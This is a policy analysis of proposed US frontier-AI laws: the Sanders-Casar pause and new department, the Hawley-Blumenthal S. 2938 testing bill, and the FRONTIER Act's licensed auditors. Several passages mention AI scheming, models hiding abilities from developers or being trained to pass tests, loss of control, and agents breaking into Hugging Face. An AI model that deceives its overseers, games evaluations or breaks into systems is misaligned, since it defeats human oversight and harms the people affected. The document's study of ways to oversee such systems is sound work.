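| Which models the pause covers | Those at or above 10^25 operations | Very little |
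| When the pause ends | When the department has its staff, clear rules and a review process | What the rules contain and how soon they appear |
| Who may build advanced AI afterward | Companies with a charter | The conditions for getting and keeping one |
| Which models the public may use | Those with the department's approval | The passing scores and each decision |
| What happens to a dangerous model | The department may restrict or disable it | Whether and when to give the order |

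The advisory board could comment on anything in the last column but would decide none of it. Congress has set the training threshold, which anyone can check by arithmetic, but has left most judgments about danger to the secretary.

### The advisory board

The outside experts would sit on an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary gives the board one job, to provide "independent scientific and technical advice", and requires its members to be experts on AI. Sanders went further on September 23, saying that "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" would develop the safety rules, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But the list of provisions in the same press release gives the scientists only an advisory role. If that list is right, the secretary could approve a model even if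 the board unanimously warned against it.

The sponsors' summaries leave out how many members the advisory board would have, who would appoint them, how long they would serve and what financial ties they could have. If the bill leaves these points open too, the secretary would probably choose the members and could replace them. Other agencies replace their advisers fairly often. In 2021, President Biden's EPA administrator dismissed the members of two science advisory panels that included many appointees from Trump's first term. The Trump administration dismissed their successors in January 2025.

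Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid, because many people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or own shares in them. Federal law generally bars advisers who serve as temporary government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. The official who appoints an adviser can waive this rule if the government's need for the adviser's expertise outweighs the conflict. Advisers who sit on a committee to represent an industry are mostly exempt from it.

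The AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security created in 2024 had 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Sanders says he wants to stop "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" from writing their own rules. He could be sure of that only if the statute limited who could serve on the proposed advisory board.

The public also might not see the board's advice, because the bill might exempt the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Even if the Act applied, it would not require the secretary to respond to the board's recommendations. The board would have some leverage over rules, because it could file its advice as a public comment and the department would have to respond to any significant point. It would have no such leverage over decisions to approve individual models.

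Congress could borrow a rule from the Clean Air Act. When the EPA proposes an air-quality standard that differs in an important way from its science committee's recommendations, it must explain why. A similar duty would leave the final decision with the secretary but give judges and reporters a specific explanation to check.

### Department or commission

At least one member of Congress besides Sanders and Casar wants a department. A House bill of June 15, 2026, would establish a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. It has no co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

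The main argument for a department is that voters would know whom to blame. The Senate would confirm the secretary, congressional committees could demand testimony, and a president could not disown the decisions of someone he can dismiss. The secretary could also argue as an equal with the heads of the Defense Department, which buys AI, the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports, and the State Department, which negotiates treaties. The president would still settle any dispute.

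A White House adviser would have less authority than the proposed department. ExecutiveGov reported that Trump planned to form an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. In October he gave the job to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). A czar can coordinate policy but cannot refuse a company permission to train a model unless a statute grants that power.

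The president might want more superintelligence research, as Trump says he does. The secretary he appoints could not repeal the ban, but could choose lenient tests, approve every application and fill the advisory board with supporters of such research. The White House budget office, which reviews major rules before agencies publish them, could also weaken a strict draft rule.

Even the ban would depend on enforcement. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally won't order an agency to act against a violator. In 2024, Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump nevertheless told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year while his administration arranged a sale.

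*Trump v. Slaughter* has largely closed off the obvious alternative, an independent commission whose members the president could not dismiss over policy.

A commission could still restrain a permissive president if models were illegal until it approved them, because a model would stay illegal while the commission was unable to act. If Congress required four of the five commissioners to approve a model, a president who fired two skeptical commissioners would have too few votes until the Senate confirmed replacements. Trump's firing of a National Labor Relations Board member in January 2025 similarly left the board without the quorum it needed to decide cases for most of that year.

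The same rule would let a president who opposes AI block every new model by leaving seats empty. That may be acceptable to someone who fears approving a dangerous model more than blocking a safe one. The sponsors consider superintelligence an existential threat, so a deadlocked commission with a high voting requirement looks safer to them than a department under a president who wants to win an AI race.

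Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposes making the evaluators more independent of the president. He wants a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the government could later make this mandatory. The body would test for cybersecurity, biological threats and attempts to bypass safeguards, and would update its evaluations every quarter, which is much faster than federal rulemaking.

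The president would not appoint such a body's staff, but the companies under review would pay them. It also could not easily make final decisions on its own. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had a chance to review the decision. A federal official would likely also have to agree to any final decision to block a model's release, and the president could probably dismiss that official.

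Other critics doubt that a powerful new regulator is wise in any form. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, advise against a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They would begin by improving the government's ability to understand automated AI research. Their caution makes sense given the uncertainty about how dangerous such research will be. But if officials learn that a model is dangerous and have no power to stop it, they can only ask the developer to wait.

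### Finding experts and protecting the models

Any of these regulators would need people who can tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and most people with that skill work for AI companies. The top salary on the general federal pay scale is just under $200,000, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Congress could let the department pay more, as it does for several financial regulators, but not enough to match those offers.

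Stock ownership would also complicate hiring. A researcher who joined the department from OpenAI would have to sell any OpenAI stock, which can be hard to do while a company is private, or stay out of decisions that affect the company, which would include most of the important ones. If the department hired only people without such ties, it would miss much of the recent expertise.

Recruiting enough experts would be hard but not impossible. Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and he had earlier worked at OpenAI. Some current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill and might want to help carry it out. The pause could also help, because researchers who joined those companies to train the next big model would have less to do. The department would not need to match the companies' total staff, since only a handful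 of American developers train models of this size.

Thorough testing also creates a security risk. To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, officials need deep access to it, possibly including the weights. If a foreign government stole those weights, it could run the model without restrictions and without paying to train it. Federal custody would not guarantee that the weights stayed secure. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people.

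Jayapal's bill would have the government test models in its own facilities. That would let officials control the conditions, but it would put copies of rival companies' models in one place, creating an attractive target. Testing inside each company avoids the extra copies, but the company could watch the tests and might train its next model to pass them. A sensible compromise would be for officials to run secret tests in a sealed part of the company's data center. The published descriptions don't specify where the department would conduct its inspections.

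### How long the pause might last

The Department of Homeland Security opened quickly because it took over existing agencies. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programs in 2003. The proposed AI department would have little to take over, since the closest federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, is tiny compared with the agencies that formed Homeland Security.

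The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer match. Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened a year later. It issued its main mortgage rule in January 2013, just before its statutory deadline, and the rule took effect a year after that. On the same schedule, an AI department that Congress created in July 2027 would issue its first major rule in January 2030. The pause would last two and a half years, or three and a half if companies had to wait for the rule to take effect.

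Congress could speed up rulemaking by letting the department issue temporary rules first and take comments later. Homeland Security did this with security rules for chemical plants, which it published in April 2007, six months after Congress asked for them. Approving the plants' individual security plans went much more slowly. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office estimated that Homeland Security would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 plans. An AI department would have far fewer applicants, but reviewing each model would take more work than reviewing a chemical plant's security plan.

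Stan reports that the pause could not end until the department was fully staffed. Hardly any federal department fills every post, so on a literal reading the pause might never end. A court would probably read the condition more sensibly, but drafters could avoid a lawsuit by naming the posts that must be filled and the official who certifies that the conditions have been met. They could also add a date by which Congress must vote on extending the pause. That would give companies more certainty, but also a reason to wait out the department instead of cooperating with it.

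### Agreements with other countries

Roll Call reports that the department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. Presumably, the State Department would lead the talks and the AI department would supply the technical knowledge. Negotiators would need to know, for example, how inspectors could tell that a foreign data center was training a forbidden model rather than running an ordinary chatbot. Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology faster so that countries that distrust each other can check compliance.

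Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has asked for a more modest step, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That seems a more realistic start than a worldwide ban, because both governments could accept inspections without giving up their most advanced projects.

Congress can tell the two departments to seek an agreement, but it cannot make the president sign one, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The published descriptions of the bill include no deadline for starting talks and no duty to report progress. The bill would also make export controls part of the effort. The Commerce Department runs the controls on advanced chips, so unless the bill transfers that power, the AI secretary would have to persuade the commerce secretary or the president to use it.

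## Federal testing by the Energy Department: the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the Energy Department test the most advanced AI models but would not let it block a release based on the results. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, almost a year before Sanders and Casar announced theirs.

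### What a developer would have to do

S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used several times that amount to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. The bill would therefore cover the few companies at the frontier and almost no one else, though compute is an imperfect guide to danger.

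The energy secretary could propose a different definition by rule, but the rule would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a veto override. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with 9×10^25 operations, the model would stay outside the program until Congress acted, even if the secretary had already proposed a new rule.

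Developers above the threshold would have to participate in the department's testing program and, when the secretary requests them, hand over the materials it needs. These could include the source code, the training data, the weights, the software through which people use the model, and details of its design and training. The same duties would apply to anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a model, so a startup that heavily retrained another company's published model might be asked for training data it never had.

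Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both duties. Deploying means selling a model, releasing it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. The minimum penalty would be a much smaller burden for Google than for a startup.

The bill sets no prison term, but its open-ended fine makes it risky to dispute a request. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not set penalties so heavy that companies dared not challenge a law in court. A developer that thought the department did not need its training data might make the same argument against the fine.

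The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, welcomes the bill but regrets that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use (*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, 2025). The bill is unclear about whether the department could request materials during training. It counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, but defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with the threshold amount. A secretary could cite the first phrase to request materials during training, and a company could cite the second to refuse until the run passed 10^26. MIRI is right that developers would not have to volunteer anything at these stages, so the department might never have heard of the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

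### Testing without a passing score

Early press reports made the bill sound like a licensing law. Nextgov's headline was *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), and Reason (2025) wrote that developers would submit information for "testing and approval".

The bill contains no approval step or passing score, and it gives the secretary no power to refuse a release over a bad result. If testers found that a model hid its abilities from its developers, they would have to tell the company. The company could still release the model, provided it had taken part in the testing and supplied what the secretary requested.

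The department would have to create the program within 90 days of enactment. The bill provides no new money for it (Coyle 2025, *Review*), so the secretary would have to pay the testers from existing budgets. Missing the deadline would probably not delay any releases, because a court would be unlikely to fine companies for failing to join a program that did not exist. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same inaction would prolong the pause.

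Once the program was running, its testers would try to get past each model's refusals, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. They would estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary of the government, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Testers can check whether a model will write malicious code, but it is hard to imagine a laboratory test for its effect on employment.

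The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so every current model could probably produce one. The definition would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200, as well as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such breadth would be a serious flaw in a criminal ban, but S. 2938 uses the definition only to guide testers, who can ignore the trivial cases.

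The secretary might still be able to delay a release. The bill doesn't define "participate" and sets no deadline for the tests. If the department decided that a developer hadn't participated until the tests were over, a slow test would amount to a temporary refusal. A company could reply that the program only has to "offer" testing, which suggests that developers must cooperate but needn't wait for the evaluation to finish.

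Coyle, who writes about security regulation, calls the arrangement "a de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into active regulation, and notes that nothing in the bill prohibits the department from regulating. The label is fair, because compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already a kind of regulation. The lack of a prohibition matters less, because an agency can regulate only if Congress gives it the power.

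Coyle also worries that the department could share developers' secrets, including in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. The act exempts trade secrets and classified material, and a separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Developers have more reason to worry about other federal agencies that want to see their models.

### A definition of superintelligence without a ban

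S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all three of the following characteristics, or that someone can easily modify to have them.

- It can let a machine or program work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" while pursuing broad objectives.
- It can let a machine or program "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", with decision-making, learning and adapting among them.
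- It can let a machine or program "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

An AGI that matches human ability would meet the ability test, as it would under Sanders and Casar's first summary. But S. 2938 also requires the other two characteristics, so an AI system that does every office job as well as a person, but works only on short assignments and cannot alter itself, would not be a superintelligence under this bill.

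The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the third characteristic easier to meet, so even a coding agent that can edit its own settings might qualify. The first two would exclude more systems.

Nothing becomes illegal when a model meets the definition. The program uses the term only in its assessments and advice to Congress, so a disagreement about "most domains" would affect a report's wording but would not send anyone to prison. The vagueness is therefore much more tolerable than in the Sanders-Casar bill.

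### What the secretary could recommend, and who would decide

The secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, and then update it at least once a year. If the program opened on the last permitted day, its testers would have about nine months to gather evidence for the first version.

The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and an oversight structure, all based on the test results. It must also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need. An energy secretary could therefore recommend something like the Sanders-Casar department.

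Congress would make the final choice, because the recommendations would not bind developers until Congress put them into a law, which the president could veto. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would have to develop options for preventing or managing it. The most drastic option the bill names is "potential nationalization". A president could not take over OpenAI on the energy secretary's recommendation alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would also have to compensate the company's owners.

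The secretary would still have a lot of influence over what Congress knows. So would the president, whose budget office normally reviews departments' legislative proposals before Congress sees them. A secretary who shared Trump's views could order easy tests and recommend a token license.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because much of the testing would be classified. The bill requires reports only to the participating companies and to Congress, although Blumenthal said the program would be "providing the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office.

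### Why the Energy Department

Neither senator's statement explains why they chose the Energy Department. The most likely reason is its work on nuclear weapons. The department owns Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design American warheads, and many of their employees are cleared to handle nuclear secrets. A tester has to know how nuclear bombs work to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and most employees of AI companies are not legally allowed to see that information. Anthropic began working with the department's nuclear weapons agency on such tests in 2024. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

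The Energy Department could start much sooner than a new department. It already has secure buildings, cleared staff and a Senate-confirmed secretary, so starting within 90 days would be ambitious but not absurd. It has less expertise in civil liberties and labor markets. Its computers are also vulnerable to intrusion. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into some systems at its nuclear weapons agency, although the department described the impact as minimal.

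The department also has its own reasons to want AI to succeed. In November 2025, Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 24 organizations that signed agreements to take part. The department has offered its land for data centers. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration had already called for faster data-center permits and more energy capacity, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

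A tester who reported that an OpenAI model schemes would therefore be criticizing one of the department's partners, and perhaps a tool its own scientists use. Managers might soften the finding or delay it until after the model's release. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its research and weapons work later passed to the Energy Department.

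The conflict of interest would do less harm here than in a licensing agency, because the department could not approve a dangerous model. But the program is meant to give Congress reliable evidence, and a tester with a stake in the results is poorly suited to provide it. As its main protection, the bill requires independent outside assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible".

The Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the obvious alternative. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering how the government might block the release of an unsafe model, with a right to challenge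 the decision in federal court. The power to block a release would be stronger than any in S. 2938. But moving the tests to Commerce would not remove the conflict, since that department's job is to promote American business.

### From a license to a test

In September 2023, two years before their bill, Hawley and Blumenthal published a much stricter framework for AI legislation, built around a licensing body. It drew on hearings at which Sam Altman had supported an independent agency and licenses, while IBM and Google argued against a new oversight office, as Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*. The table compares the bill with the version of the framework from Senator Blumenthal's office.

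| | 2023 framework | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new independent oversight body | The energy secretary |
| What a developer needs | A license, which depends on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting | Participation in the program and delivery of requested materials |
| Which AI | Advanced general-purpose models, plus high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Systems above 10^26 operations |
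| Conflicts of interest | Strong rules for the body's staff | No rules |
| Public information | A public database of models and serious incidents | No duty to publish |
| Lawsuits by victims | Included | Not included |

Hawley kept lawsuits on his agenda through the AI LEAD Act, a separate bill on developers' liability for harm. He introduced it in the same week as S. 2938, Reason reported. Licensing remains in S. 2938 only as a subject on which the secretary must make recommendations.

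The bill's purpose clause, which says that regulatory decisions should rest on "empirical testing", suggests one reason for the retreat. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had argued in its comments on the framework that the government must define what it means by safety, responsibility and harm before it can license AI companies. Under S. 2938, the government would test models first and use the results to write those definitions. That is a sensible way to learn, but companies could keep selling models that the testers considered dangerous until Congress passed another law.

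Politics probably mattered too. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). When the bill appeared, Republicans controlled Congress and the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation, as Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted. Congress would have been unlikely to create a new licensing agency, and since *Trump v. Slaughter*, such an agency would probably have had little independence from the president.

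### Where the bill stands

S. 2938 had not become law as of December 2026 and seems never to have left committee. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. According to the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* page, the committee had taken no recorded action by June 2026, and the bill had two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Republican from Tennessee.

The sponsors tried to revive the bill after the summer's break-ins. In a September letter, they urged congressional leaders to hold a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump said existing law was adequate. The rival talks over the Commerce Department's powers had also stalled by the end of the month (Everett and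 Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Like the Sanders-Casar bill, S. 2938 will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a new version would need at least four Republicans, presumably including Hawley. Overriding a veto would take at least eleven Republicans if every senator voted, and two-thirds of the House.

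Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, says he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has asked his party's leaders for a "day one plan", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. His priorities include strong requirements for third-party evaluation.

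## Licensing the auditors instead of the developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, want the largest AI developers to hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. An auditor could call a company's safeguards inadequate but could not stop it from releasing a model. Only the commerce secretary could do that, by emergency order.

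The sponsors published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), they split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier models became H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on July 23. Both versions call the auditors "independent verification organizations". Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed them, while the July bill gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

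### Following a plan and having a good one

A compliance auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, while an adequacy assessor checks whether the plan is good enough. Suppose a plan allows the release of any model that answers fewer than 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, and a model scores 75%. A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong with releasing it, but an adequacy assessor might object that a model scoring 60% could already help someone make a virus more contagious.

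For example, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's own weapons threshold. A compliance auditor would check whether Anthropic had applied the threshold correctly, while an adequacy assessor could say the threshold was too high.

Illinois SB 315 requires only compliance audits, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and meet the Act's size tests.

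| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
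| Auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor, who needs no license | A licensed auditor |
| Subject | Whether the developer follows its plan | Whether the developer follows its plan | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A compliance audit is fairly easy for a company to accept because it only holds the company to the plan it wrote itself. The company can also pass by weakening that plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could do this and publish its reasons up to 30 days later, as long as the new plan met the under secretary's minimum requirements.

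California has focused on who may audit AI systems. Two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, became law in September 2026. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813 originally called for the state to designate private organizations that could certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would get some protection in injury lawsuits. Both bills spent more than a year in the legislature, so the enacted terms may differ.

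### From the license to the emergency order

An auditor seeking a federal license would send the under secretary a plan describing its tests, its methods and how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary would have to find that the auditor is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on licenses but not decide them. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, and the president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so the White House would have considerable influence over who gets a license.

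The developer would then choose a licensed auditor. The bill doesn't specify who pays for an adequacy assessment, but companies normally pay the auditors they hire. For compliance audits, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For adequacy assessments, the bill instead requires the under secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules.

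The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and a developer that refused could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. After the Hugging Face break-in, a licensed auditor could have asked for the June records that OpenAI left out of the outside review. It would also have had to report any important limit on its access. The assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill largely leaves out.

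The auditor would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. The developer would have 14 days to describe the fixes it has made or plans to make, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether they are adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send that judgment to the under secretary and publish the report with sensitive parts removed.

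The July text requires developers to respond to the auditor, but not to make the changes the auditor considers necessary. In June, a Trahan aide had told Transformer that the introduced bill would compel companies to make them. If a developer truthfully answered that it planned to change nothing, the under secretary could order another assessment but not the changes.

The government has little power unless a catastrophe is imminent. An auditor who finds such a risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary may then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer can ask for a quick hearing within the department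 and can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

The secretary could also ignore the auditor's warning. The bill requires the secretary to notify Congress of every order, but not of warnings that don't lead to an order. State attorneys general who sign up would receive the warnings but could not suspend the model. Even the president would need the secretary's order to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

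This leaves a large gap between inadequate safeguards and imminent disaster. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix problems earlier. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 Trahan outlined a revision that would let federal officials order such fixes. That would remove the bill's most serious weakness.

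### How much risk is acceptable

The auditor would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as helping to build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

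Suppose an auditor estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model contributes to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives. If the auditor also expects the model to save 200 lives by speeding up medical research, the model passes. If the auditor expects it to save only 50, it fails, even though the risk of an attack is the same.

Governments judge many other risks this way, but they usually have accident records to work from. No one can estimate either number well for a new AI model, and the developer has a strong incentive to supply optimistic forecasts of the benefits. Two competent auditors could easily disagree, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. The auditor's numbers would determine the result, even though Congress would write the formula and the under secretary would approve the methods.

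### Why use private auditors?

The sponsors' main argument is that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts it. They can pay more than the federal pay scale allows and change a test without a year of rulemaking. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. This flexibility is an advantage because tests go out of date quickly. The bill also requires the under secretary to revoke an auditor's license if its methods become obsolete.

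Licensed auditors would have less of a hiring advantage over a federal agency than it seems. They must be independent of the AI industry, so hiring researchers who own stock in a developer would be as awkward for them as for the agency.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, some in the industry object that audits could expose trade secrets. The bill lets developers impose reasonable security rules on auditors and exempts audit reports from public records requests. Theft of the model weights is the more serious danger, as it is with government testing.

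### The warning from credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies show how badly this kind of arrangement can fail. Since the early 1970s, bond issuers rather than investors have paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch for most ratings. The agencies were also officially recognized, and many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. A bank that bundled mortgages into securities could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most generous.

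In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. The federal commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given the top rating that year eventually lost it. This was partly an honest mistake, because the rating agencies' models relied on years when house prices had mostly risen. But the agencies had little reason to look for the mistake, because an agency that became more cautious would have lost business to its rivals.

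AI auditors might depend on their clients even more than the rating agencies did. The agencies had many customers, but perhaps ten American companies at most would need an adequacy assessment, so losing one could cost an auditor a large part of its income.

Bad audits would also be harder to notice than bad ratings, which mortgage defaults exposed within a couple of years. Even if lax auditing doubled the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance of ten years without one would be 82%. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the government could learn little about an auditor's work from a decade without a disaster. The under secretary would have to check the work directly, for example by ordering a second assessment, which the bill allows. The bill also requires the under secretary to revoke an auditor's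 license if models the auditor verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

AI auditors would face less pressure than the rating agencies did in one respect. Few investors might buy a mortgage security without a high rating, but a developer could still release its model after a bad assessment. That would change if Congress adopted Trahan's revision, because a strict auditor would then harm its client much more. Giving the assessments legal force would therefore make it more important to solve the payment problem.

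The bill would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that an auditor's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection makes sense. When Congress exposed rating agencies to more liability in 2010, the agencies refused to let companies cite their ratings in offering documents, and regulators quickly waived a rule that required certain issuers to include them. An auditor that might have to pay for a pandemic probably couldn't get insurance, but a cap on damages would deal with that without excusing gross negligence.

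### Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer

The most direct remedy for the payment conflict is for someone other than the developer to assign the auditor. Senator Al Franken proposed this for credit ratings in 2010, with a board choosing which agency gave a mortgage security its first rating. The Senate approved the proposal, but the final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never put it into effect.

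Experimental evidence suggests that assigning auditors can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less. But smoke is much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe, so rechecking an AI auditor's work would produce less certain answers.

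Congress could add a similar fund to the FRONTIER Act, which would already let the under secretary collect fees from large developers to run a public registry. But an under secretary who wanted quick releases could assign lenient auditors. Assigning licensed auditors at random would reduce that risk, though it would work poorly if there were only two or three. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many auditors there are and how independent they seem.

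### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, some state laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names Illinois SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

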